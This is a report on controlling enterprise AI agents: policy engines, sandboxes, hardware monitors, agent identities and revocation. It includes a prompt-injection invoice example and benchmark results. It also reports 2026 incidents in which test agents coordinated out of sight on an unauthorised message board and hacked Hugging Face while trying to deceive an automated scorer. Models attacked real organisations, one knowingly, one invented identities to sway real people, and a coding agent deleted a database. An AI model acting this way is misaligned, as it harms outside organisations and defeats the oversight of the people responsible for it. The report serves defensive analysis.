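- If any rule forbids a request, the engine refuses it, however many other rules permit it.

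The order of the rules makes no difference, so an administrator can add a rule that forbids all payments and know, without reading the other rules, that none of them will override it.

Conditions can refer to the details of a tool call. One example in Amazon's documentation lets a particular user issue refunds only below a set amount. OpenShell's rules for ordinary web services are less precise because they match on method and path. Payments of 50 euros and 50,000 euros may use the same method and path and differ only in the body of the request.

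Someone who doesn't know Cedar can describe a rule in plain English and have the service draft it. The service checks the draft against the descriptions of the available tools, so that a rule can't depend on a detail the tool never receives. It also uses automated reasoning to flag drafts that would permit too much or too little, or that contain a condition that can never be true. A person still has to read the draft, because an instruction such as "Let the agent pay small invoices" gives no amount, and a limit of 5,000 euros would pass the checks just as a limit of 500 would. Like OpenShell, the service can log violations without blocking them while a company tries out its rules.

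The engine can refuse only the calls that pass through the gateway. An agent that also has a command line, an open network connection and the bank's access key could send its payment order directly. The two kinds of product therefore work well together, because a sandbox that blocks all other connections forces the agent to use the gateway, which checks the amount.

### Three requests from the invoice agent

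The company with the invoices might combine both kinds of rule in a short policy. Written in plain words, it could look like this:

```
ALLOW   reading the invoices folder on the mail server
ALLOW   reading supplier and invoice records in the accounts system
ALLOW   payments under 5,000 euros through the bank's payment tool
REFUSE  everything else
```

The agent first requests a new invoice from the mail server. The supervisor confirms that the server is on the list, that an approved program is making the connection, and that the request only reads from the invoices folder. It then replaces the placeholder with the mailbox's real password and forwards the request, so the agent gets the invoice without ever holding the password.

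This invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the company's supplier list to an outside address for "verification". If the model follows the instruction, it reads the supplier list, which the policy allows, and tries to upload it. The outside address matches no rule, so the supervisor blocks the connection and logs the attempt. This works even if nobody recognises the trick, but the supervisor would also have blocked the agent from sending the list to the company's own auditor for a good reason.

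The next invoice is the forged one for 4,900 euros, with the fraudster's account number. The policy engine permits the payment under the third rule because it uses the right tool and the amount is under 5,000 euros. The rule has no condition requiring that the company actually owe the money.

The company can improve the rule by permitting payments only to accounts on an approved list, which Cedar can express. The forged invoice then fails because the fraudster's account isn't on the list. But somebody has to update the list when suppliers change banks. If the agent can do it, the fraudster only needs to persuade the agent to take one more step. Giving the job to a clerk is safer because the clerk can telephone the supplier, but the clerk still has to decide whether the change is genuine and can be deceived.

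Another option is to have a person approve every payment. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* recommends a design whose first phase requires human approval for any action that changes the state of a system, which includes payments. But a clerk who approves forty routine payments a day may soon stop reading them closely, as Claude Code's users do with permission prompts.

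### A monitor on a separate processor

OpenShell's supervisor is software that, under Docker, runs on the same machine as the agent. An agent that broke out of the sandbox and took over the machine might be able to tamper with the supervisor. NVIDIA designed Sentry for this case. It runs on the BlueField-4 DPU rather than the server's own processor, so taking over the server does not give an agent control of Sentry.

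In NVIDIA's design, agents run on one set of machines and the model on another, with the BlueField-4 on the only path between them. An agent needs the model for every turn of its loop, so if Sentry cuts the path, the agent can't plan another step, even if it controls the server it runs on. But a program it has already started could keep running on that server until something else stops it.

NVIDIA (2026) describes two main parts. DOCA Tower is a proxy, a program that the agent's incoming and outgoing traffic must pass through. Most of this traffic is encrypted. According to the AI-generated summary accompanying NVIDIA's description, Tower decrypts it and checks the requests against rules written for Open Policy Agent, the policy engine that OpenShell also uses. This gives Sentry an independent record of what the agent and the model exchange. However, the contents of the company's invoices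 also pass through Tower in readable form, so the company has one more component to protect.

DOCA Argus, the other part, inspects the memory of the agent's server from outside and can help detect an intruder or a misbehaving agent. Because it doesn't rely on software on the server, malicious software there can't simply give it a false report. OODA Loop's *Nvidia introduces DOCA Argus to bring real-time threat detection to AI infrastructure* repeated claims in 2025 that Argus detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than comparable tools and does not slow the system down. Neither claim covers how many threats it misses.

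The same AI-generated summary says that Sentry also uses AI models to classify an agent's communications and detect when its behaviour drifts. Separate hardware keeps the agent from interfering with such a classifier or switching it off, but doesn't make its judgements more accurate. The agent might still get past the classifier, as some actions got past auto mode.

When an agent tries to cross its software boundary, Sentry can quarantine it, isolating it from the systems around it. NVIDIA claims this happens "within milliseconds", though HotHardware noted at the launch that there were few details about how. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how long an agent can misbehave before Sentry detects it. The payment of 4,900 euros crosses no boundary, so Sentry would act only if one of its classifiers flagged it as suspicious.

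Few enterprises could use Sentry today without buying new equipment. Sentry is part of a reference design, a blueprint that manufacturers and customers use to build systems, and HotHardware wrote in September that it was available only on NVIDIA's own servers. OpenShell is free and also runs on other companies' processors, so an enterprise with ordinary servers can use the sandbox and the supervisor but not the independent monitor.

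### What researchers have measured

Vendors have published few figures on how well their rules work. Academic researchers have measured similar designs, mostly on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and chat applications. The agent carries out ordinary tasks while some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. Researchers record the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants, and utility, the share of ordinary tasks it completes. They need both numbers because a system that refused every request would stop all attacks but complete no tasks.

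| System | What it enforces | Attack success on AgentDojo | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Rules on tools and their inputs | 41.2% without it, 2.2% with it; 0% in a later version of the paper | Largely preserved, according to its authors |
| CaMeL | Rules on where data came from and where it may go | Aims to prevent whole classes of attack by design | 77% of tasks completed, against 84% without it |

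Progent, presented by Shi, He and colleagues in 2025, resembles AgentCore Policy in that written rules state which tools an agent may call and with which inputs, and ordinary code enforces them. Its benchmark results are good, but the setting suited the method because the researchers knew the benchmark's tools and the kind of work involved when they prepared the rules. An enterprise has to write its rules for tasks that it can only partly foresee. The researchers also found that a language model could generate effective rules, which would save work but brings back the risk of a faulty draft.

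*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that addresses a problem rules on single actions don't solve. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. Another model reads the emails and documents but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether data from that source may be used for that purpose.

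For the invoice agent, the program might take the supplier's name and the amount from the email, look up the supplier's account number in the accounts system, and pay that account. The forged account number in the email would then never reach the bank. If the program took the account number from the email instead, a rule could refuse the payment because the number came from outside the company. The fraudster could still invent a debt in a real supplier's name or ask for too much, since the amount comes from the email. The money would then go to the real supplier, which makes the fraud pointless for most criminals, but the company would still lose time and perhaps money.

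CaMeL's protection reduces the share of tasks completed from 84% to 77%. Some tasks, such as "Do whatever the email asks," are hard to plan before anyone has read the documents, and people do give agents instructions like that. Somebody also has to write the rules on data, and the system may have to ask the user about cases the rules don't settle.

These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, which followed planted instructions far more often than the latest models do. A rule engine can stop few additional attacks when the model resists nearly all of them on its own, as the newest Claude models did in Trajectory Labs' test. But GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse in that test, and a company may switch to a weaker or cheaper model without rewriting its policy.

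Low attack success rates on a fixed benchmark can also mislead. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Those defences mainly relied on prompts, training or filters, whereas an attacker can't get past a fixed rule by persuasion. But an attacker who knows the rules can still look for harmful actions they permit, which a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure.

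### What permission rules miss

A rule applies only to actions that pass through the check. An enterprise may forget a second tool that reaches the same account, or rely on a restriction that its own systems don't enforce. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, OpenShell's outer network barrier depends on a networking component that the enterprise installs, and NVIDIA tells operators to verify that it works. The sandbox software can also have flaws. NVIDIA told Reuters that its platform could have prevented July's breach of Hugging Face, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents*. The claim is plausible because the agents used stolen credentials and OpenShell can withhold credentials. But the agents escaped a restricted environment by combining several vulnerabilities, and showing that they couldn't find any in OpenShell would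 require testing it against equally capable agents.

A policy can also be wrong. Its author may have allowed too much, left it in audit mode, or written it for a task that has since changed. Rules that are too strict also cause harm. If they make the agent fail every day, somebody will eventually widen the policy to stop the complaints, and the new rule may be much broader than the task requires. Logic-based checks find many of these errors, but only where the company has clearly stated what it wants to prevent.

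An agent can do harm with permitted tools even when the policy is enforced correctly. NVIDIA has claimed that an agent in OpenShell cannot "leak credentials or private data, even if compromised", but its security guide warns that data could leak through any permitted destination. If the policy lets the invoice agent write to a supplier, the agent can also send that supplier information it should have kept private. NVIDIA's claim therefore holds only for destinations the policy does not permit.

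Harmful sequences are even harder to catch, because each step can be harmless on its own. Suppose the company lets its agent read all supplier contracts and answer suppliers' questions by email. Both permissions are reasonable, but together they let the agent read one supplier's prices and mention them in a reply to a competitor. A rule that checks one request at a time has no basis for refusing that email. To catch it, the system has to record what the agent has read and restrict what it may do afterwards, as CaMeL does by tracking data. This also delays more legitimate work, since an agent that has read any contract might have to ask a person before it answers any supplier.

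## Agent identities, registries and revocation in the enterprise

A company can't suspend an agent or track what it has read without knowing that the agent exists. Employees can now build agents themselves, so the number of agents grows quickly. Microsoft had more than 100,000 agents on its own tenant, its separate area in the Microsoft cloud, when it announced Agent 365 in November 2025. A year later, according to Microsoft (2026), organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365. That figure excludes agents that companies don't know about, which are the harder problem.

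There is little good evidence on how many companies could list all their agents. ServiceNow, which sells software for running companies' internal services, published an index in which every bank used AI but only 24% had governance that matched their use of it. Help Net Security's *ServiceNow gives AI agents a passport, and limits on what they can do* (2026) repeats the figure without a sample size, and ServiceNow sells a remedy for this gap. The figure also covers AI governance in general, so a bank among the 24% might still be unable to list its agents. Some companies treat agents much like staff. LTM, a ServiceNow customer, says it has given each of its 1,500 agents an employee ID and a manager.

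### Whose name appears in the log

Whether the invoice agent borrows the clerk's permissions or has an identity of its own determines what an investigator finds after a bad payment.

| How the invoice agent signs in | Whose name the sign-in log shows | What the company can suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Through the clerk's own open session | The clerk's | Only the clerk's account |
| With its own identity, on the clerk's behalf | The clerk's, with a mark that an agent was involved | The agent, while the clerk keeps working |
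| With its own identity and its own access | The agent's | The agent, while the clerk keeps working |

An agent acting through a clerk's open session is the worst case, because the log would record a payment made by the agent under the clerk's name. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, counts agents that pass as human users among the biggest risks.

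The advantage of borrowed permissions is that the agent can't open anything the clerk couldn't. An agent with its own access may serve several clerks, and it could show one of them a file that only another is allowed to read. It also has no obvious person to answer for it, so the company has to appoint one.

In Microsoft's Entra, an agent identity is a special type of the account Entra gives to software. To reach a service, the agent needs a token, a short-lived digital pass. Microsoft issues user tokens to agents that work for a person and application tokens to agents that work alone.

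In June 2026, Microsoft told customers that its audit logs did not distinguish agents from other accounts by default. An agent identity looked like ordinary software. Some agents also have a user account, which they need for services built for people, and actions taken through that account looked like a person's. Investigators had to look up each account to tell whether it belonged to an agent. Newer documentation for Microsoft's cloud in China describes a field that marks whether an actor is an agent. But a program that collects the logs automatically must request the newer values to receive the one that identifies an agent's user account.

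### One agent's path through Agent 365

Suppose someone in the finance department built the invoice agent on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications, and never told the IT department. IT can find it by connecting the company's Amazon account to Agent 365, which copies the account's agents into its registry. According to Microsoft's instructions from June, an administrator had to start each update manually, and scheduled updates were planned but not yet available. An agent built after one update could be missing from the registry until the next.

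If the clerk had installed an agent on a laptop, the company would need a different method. Microsoft's device security and management programs, Defender and Intune, can look for agents on Windows computers. According to Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance*, the programs started in May with only OpenClaw, a personal assistant. Neither method would find an agent on an employee's private computer.

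Once IT has found the invoice agent, its registry entry shows where it was created, who owns it and which tools it uses. Entra then creates an identity for it from a template called a blueprint. The identity has no password or key, so the blueprint obtains tokens for it after a user or administrator consents. This means a forged invoice can't trick the agent into revealing a lasting Entra credential. But many agents can share a blueprint, and an attacker who took over the blueprint could obtain tokens for all of them.

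Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* says each identity should also have a human sponsor who is accountable for what the agent may access and how long it exists. Sponsors typically come from the team that uses the agent, and Microsoft gives them only limited power to manage it. If a sponsor leaves or changes jobs, a Microsoft workflow can transfer the role automatically. This keeps the agent from being left without a sponsor, though the new sponsor may not know what the agent does.

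The agent starts with few permissions. Its owner, its sponsor or the agent itself can request more, in bundles that Microsoft calls access packages. Entra applies its access rules whenever the agent requests a token. A rule can block every agent that Microsoft's software rates as high-risk, or run in a trial mode that only reports what it would have blocked. These rules determine whether the invoice agent gets into the accounts system, but a policy engine or the bank must still enforce the 5,000-euro limit on payments.

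While the agent works, Agent 365 can show what people asked it, which tools it called and whether it succeeded, but only on platforms that supply this information.

Retiring agents is the step companies most easily forget. Microsoft's own IT department deletes an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves. Agents that belong to a team depend on the team confirming that it is still accountable for them. Deletion can also be incomplete. In June, an agent's user account stayed in the directory after an administrator deleted the agent's identity, and it did not appear as disabled. The account could no longer sign in, so the immediate danger was small, but leftover accounts make a list of agents less reliable.

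Kantara's list of risks includes these orphaned identities and "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while its level of trust and authorisation stays the same. A model update could cause this without any change in the registry.

Several of these functions were unfinished when Microsoft put Agent 365 on general sale, and some still were in November.

| Function | 1 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
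|---|---|---|
| Control of agents that act for a user, or in the background with their own access | Generally available | Generally available |
| Registry entries for agents on outside platforms | Preview, for Amazon and Google | More platforms, with features that vary by platform |
| Automatic Entra identities for agents on outside platforms | Not in the launch announcement | Preview; roll-out across eleven platforms due to finish in December |
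| One continuously updated risk rating for each agent | Not yet in preview | Preview |

Agents that have their own access and take part in a team's work were also in preview in May. Microsoft's roadmap had planned general availability for the registry connections in July, but the November announcement still labeled the connected-platform features as preview. Gerke reported in *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* that automated lifecycle management for agent identities was in public preview. Microsoft warns that preview features aren't meant for production use. A company that bought Agent 365 in May to manage both Microsoft and Amazon agents therefore got a finished product for only some of its agents.

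### When one agent calls another

The invoice agent might ask a second agent, run by another company, to check a supplier's tax number. The second agent needs some authority to do this, but much less than the invoice agent has. At each step, the permissions should be a subset of those one step earlier:

```
Clerk            read and change supplier records; pay up to 20,000 euros
Invoice agent    read supplier records; pay up to 5,000 euros
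Checking agent   read one supplier's tax number, for ten minutes
```

If an attacker takes over the checking agent, the company loses control of one tax number for ten minutes. The attacker could make payments if the invoice agent had passed on its own token instead.

Narrowing fails when the agent at the end of the chain uses wider access of its own. If a payment agent may pay any amount and accepts requests from the invoice agent, the invoice agent could get it to pay 50,000 euros. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* warns that the company's access lists leave this gap, because they determine who may start an agent but don't restrict what it does once it is running. Customers have to restrict that separately, through the identity the agent runs under and a limit on its roles.

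OAuth, the standard that lets people connect an app to their account without giving it their password, is part of the solution. A user grants the app a token for certain kinds of access, such as reading mail. A 2020 extension called token exchange lets a service swap one token for another that names both the user and the program now acting for the user. The new token can also list earlier programs in the chain for information, but services must not base access decisions on those names. The standard lets the issuing server decide whether the new token is narrower than the old one.

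The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects agents to tools and data, bases its authorisation rules on OAuth. In the versions published in 2025, a tool server must accept only tokens issued for that server and must not forward them to another service. But authorisation is optional in MCP, and the rules cover only one connection at a time. If a clerk asks one agent to process an invoice and that agent asks another to check it, the rules don't establish that the second agent's request goes back to the clerk.

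*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same limit in OAuth. A token belongs to one service, so it can't be used to connect an agent's actions at a bank with its actions at a supplier, or to link sub-agents to the agent that created them. An agent could split a harmful task among ten sub-agents, and each service would receive only a harmless part.

### Identities that outsiders can check

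An Entra identity helps the company that issued it, but a supplier who gets a strange email from the invoice agent can't look up the agent's identity. Chan and colleagues propose shared "agent infrastructure" for such cases, meaning technical systems and protocols outside the agents that shape how agents deal with others. They compare it with traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without changing how anyone learned to drive.

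Three of the proposals concern attribution. Identity binding links an agent, or its actions, to a person or company that can answer for it. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only when the law requires. Certification attaches claims about an agent that others can verify, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one instance of an agent, meaning one copy working for one user with its own history and tools. The ID can include the agent's certificates and the link to the responsible person or company.

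With such an ID, the bank could refuse payment orders from agents that nobody is responsible for, and a regulator could trace ten sub-agents to a common source. But an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. IDs can also be stolen, and attackers could use leaked records of agents' activity to choose which agents to target. Anonymity protects whistleblowers, among others, so Chan and colleagues don't recommend identity binding for every use.

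Certificates can also be misleading. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because untrustworthy sites had more reason to want the seal. A market for agent certificates could have the same problem unless somebody oversees the certifiers.

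Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, which would let a bank shut out all agents in an emergency while still serving its human customers. They also propose rollbacks, which would reverse an agent's actions, as banks already reverse some fraudulent payments. Rollbacks would work even if few organisations adopted them, but companies might supervise their agents less if somebody else bore the cost of mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance with deductibles as a possible solution. Their paper is a research agenda and does not test whether the proposals work.

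*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace agents without registering them all in advance. An investigator plants distinctive text, called a canary, in content that the unknown agent will process. The vendor behind the agent then searches its records for the canary to find the responsible account. In tests on real agents, this method detected word-based canaries almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. Canaries based on meaning also survived paraphrasing, and filtering them out made the agent worse at its task. The method requires a vendor that holds the records and agrees to search them, so it is little help against an open-weight model on someone's own computer.

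Governments may issue identities too. Biometric Update's *Identity emerges as governance layer for agentic AI* reports that Estonia has moved to assign agents digital identities linked to a human.

### Revoking an agent's access everywhere

If the company suspends the invoice agent in Entra, the agent can't get new Entra tokens. But it may still hold an unexpired token, an Amazon key and the bank's credential, and it may have scheduled a script for Friday. Obsidian Security, a security vendor, warns that clean revocation depends on the company knowing every connection, OAuth grant and trigger tied to an agent before giving the agent access. Descope, another vendor, offers narrower controls that let an administrator withdraw one user's grant to one agent, or all of that user's agent grants across MCP servers.

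ServiceNow's AI Passport, announced on 15 October 2026, is an attempt to control what agents may do across products. ServiceNow's management console issues each agent a credential that lists its permissions, based on the company's policies and approvals, and signs it cryptographically so that others can detect forgeries. Systems such as OpenShell check the credential while the agent works and can redirect, restrict or shut down an agent that exceeds its scope. An agent that delegates work can pass on only part of its authority. Exame's *Quem controla os agentes de IA?* (2026) adds that a company can revoke individual permissions, so it could stop an invoice agent from making payments while still letting it read invoices.

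According to NVIDIA, AI Passport lets companies revoke an agent's access across software and hardware "within seconds". Help Net Security and IT-Online carried this claim in October without an independent test. ServiceNow (2026) had said only that the product was expected in the fourth quarter, so customers might not yet have been able to buy it.

A system can verify a signed credential without contacting the issuer, but then it can't detect that the issuer has revoked the credential. To enforce revocation quickly, the system can check with the issuer before every action, but the agent then depends on that connection. Alternatively, credentials can expire after a short time and need renewal. ServiceNow's announcement doesn't explain which method AI Passport uses.

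Revoking an agent's passport also works only where someone checks it. For example, if a bank doesn't check the passport, a stolen bank credential remains valid until the bank cancels it. Techzine's *ServiceNow moves beyond control tower to govern and kill enterprise AI* (2026) called ServiceNow's plan for a kill switch that reaches beyond its own platform ambitious and "technically very challenging".

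### Who controls the registry

A company that puts all its agents into one registry gives the registry's owner some power over competitors' products. Microsoft builds its own agents, and its Agent 365 registry now also covers agents from Google, Amazon, Salesforce, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Microsoft's rules already favour its own products in small ways. Agents built with Microsoft's tools join Agent 365 automatically, but customers have to connect or adapt other agents. Third-party management platforms that use application permissions can create at most 250 agent identities per blueprint, a limit that doesn't apply to Microsoft's platforms. Customers can't opt out of Entra identities for new agents built in Copilot Studio, according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*.

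A registry's owner can also change the conditions agents must meet to keep running. In *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365*, Microsoft told customers that agents registered only through an older interface would stop functioning unless they were registered again by 15 June 2026. The notice did not single out rivals' agents, but it shows that whether an agent runs can depend on the registry. In its June instructions for connecting Amazon and Google accounts, Microsoft also asked for permission to delete agents there. An administrator needs that permission to use one console to remove a dangerous agent, but a mistake or a break-in at Microsoft could then delete agents on a competitor's cloud.

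One counterargument is that no registry has a monopoly. Okta, an identity company, imports agents from Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce into its own registry and asks only for read access to list them. ServiceNow takes in security data from Agent 365, according to TechTarget's *ServiceNow reintroduces itself as an AI 'security company'*. ServiceNow says AI Passport uses open specifications, so other companies' products can issue and verify its credentials. Charles Betz, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that the contest among these consoles was "ServiceNow's to lose", which suggests he doesn't expect Microsoft to dominate.

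These arguments work better for lists of agents than for access. A company can keep the same list in Okta, ServiceNow and Microsoft, and drop one of the three lists without stopping any agent. But if the invoice agent needs a mailbox in Microsoft 365, only Entra can issue the token, whatever open credential the agent has. Microsoft's strongest hold over rivals' agents therefore comes from the email and documents that companies already keep with it. An open registry standard would not change that, but a company could depend less on Microsoft by keeping its supplier records and payments in systems that accept more than one identity provider.

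## What the 2026 incidents show about who was in control

A company with a good registry of its agents can still fail to stop one if nobody notices what the agent is doing, or if the person who notices sees no reason to act. In 2026, agents from four developers got into other organisations' systems, mostly while taking part in security tests.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could attack software. OpenAI controlled every layer of the test. It trained the models, ran the sandboxes and chose the network rules. It had also switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability.

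The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

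Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to deceive the automated scorer. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier, as the company's own technical report shows.

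| Date | What staff learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incidents were not aware of how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
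| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Staff rebuilt the service and removed exposed credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests |

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

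The decision on 27 June is the most revealing because the alarm had worked and staff could have ended the run. They knew the agents were using an improvised message board. But a hacking test is designed to produce alarming activity, so it is easy to explain an alarm away.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had attacked the company and that the company had informed law enforcement. The company did not know whose agents they were. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials only on 20 July, among files the agents had left behind. They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

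OpenAI controlled every layer, so divided control between companies can't explain this failure. What one team saw in May didn't reach the people who had to decide in July whether the tests could resume.

### One contractor and four developers

Control was divided in the tests run by Irregular, a security company that developers hire to assess models before release. Irregular builds a simulated network with a fictional target, and the model tries to break in.

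Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which noticed the open connection.

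In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and Claude got into a real database with several hundred rows. In another, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was online.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

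Other developers had the same problem. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that on 4 August OpenAI disclosed a break-in during an Irregular test, separate from the Hugging Face breach, and that Meta disclosed one the next day. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May.

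Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. Constantin concludes that the episode has more to do with managing a supplier than with what the models can do. This is partly right, because treating the incidents as four independent containment failures counts one contractor's error several times. But Anthropic's three incidents came from three different fictional scenarios, so the open connection mattered beyond the single scenario Irregular describes. The open connection also doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company.

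Irregular says that the incidents were hard to detect because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Its logs are also full of attacks, since attacking is the task. These are good reasons why monitoring failed, but either company could have checked the internet connection before the test, without any monitoring. Anthropic had written the instruction that the model had no internet access, and Irregular had built the machines that gave it access.

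### How long the affected organisations waited

| Whose agents | Who set the limits | Who ran the machines | Who noticed | When the affected organisations heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face saw the intrusion; OpenAI later linked it to its agents | Hugging Face learned whose agents they were 9 days after the break-in began |
| Anthropic's, in Irregular's tests | Anthropic in its instructions, Irregular in its network | Irregular | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | On 27 July, about three months after the earliest incidents; Anthropic had reached two of the three by 30 July |
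| Meta's and Google's, in Irregular's tests | Irregular in its network | Irregular | Irregular, which told the developers in late July | Irregular says that it had the affected parties notified, but gives no date |

Hugging Face had the shortest wait largely because it had caught the intruders itself. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

Each discovery also led to the next. Hugging Face's evidence helped OpenAI identify its own agents, and OpenAI went public on 21 July. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 old test runs. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular informed the other developers around the same time. Without Hugging Face's detection work, the spring break-ins might have stayed unknown for much longer.

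The Australian government took almost as long to learn that agents had accessed one of its sites. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) lists an Australian health and social payments portal among the government sites that OpenAI's agents accessed without authorisation, along with sites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The agents accessed the portal, which serves the Medicare health scheme, on 18 June, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. By then OpenAI had been investigating its agents' behaviour for more than seven weeks.

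The public also had to wait to learn the extent of the problem. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked the company on 7 August whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. Irregular declined to answer, and Google confirmed six weeks later that it was also affected. Irregular says it withheld its own account until its customers had commented. A contractor has an obvious commercial reason to do this, but other organisations that use the same kind of test could have checked their own systems sooner if they had known how far the problem extended.

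### Who answered for it

Nobody disputed whose models had done the damage, but the companies took responsibility to different degrees. OpenAI published a long technical account and let outside researchers examine the agents' records. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although it also described the misunderstanding with Irregular. Meta attributed the problem to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. Meta's and Irregular's statements can both be true, and they leave the affected companies with no clear answer about who should have prevented the break-ins.

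The official response began with a request to OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* reports that a group of Republican state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI agreed. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says he believes there was "no malicious intent". Whether a company is liable for actions by its agents that nobody intended is a separate legal question.

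The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach was valuable but narrow. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The public account of the alerts in May and June, and of why the tests continued, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

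METR has since called for deeper investigations. According to The Decoder, it wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether a developer's fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

Most companies will never run a hacking test, so they can learn more about their own risks from an ordinary failure. Tom's Hardware reports that earlier in 2026 a coding agent powered by Claude deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds, outside any test environment.

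To delete the database, the agent must have had access to an account or key with permission to do so. Normally, the enterprise or a supplier it chose decides which credentials an agent can access. The developer also has some control through the model's training and the harness. But the enterprise bears the loss, and it may have nobody else to notify unless the database held other people's information.

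No alert could have helped, since nobody can read a message and act on it in nine seconds. A faster automatic monitor would help only if it could identify the deletion as wrong, and a command from an account with permission to delete may look normal. The reliable protections are an account that can't delete the database and a backup that the agent can't reach. Both have to be in place beforehand, and neither requires a new product.

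### Tests with reduced safeguards

Nearly all the other cases come from tests in which developers had removed protections that customers normally get. In tests by the UK's AISI, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). ComplexDiscovery reports that the agents used Anthropic and OpenAI models, and that AISI had deliberately given them internet access and had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers.

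In the most serious episode, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence real people who maintain open-source software. AISI said that the attempts failed, that it found no resulting real-world harm and that no model had escaped its sandbox. Because the agents went beyond their task by a route that AISI had left open on purpose, the result is evidence about the models' behaviour but not about how well a sandbox holds.

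Anthropic's review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, a very different rate from AISI's. The two rates can't be compared because AISI counted any unsanctioned action by agents with open internet access, while Anthropic looked for break-ins across a large mixture of tests. Neither rate is an estimate of how often an agent that processes invoices would overstep.

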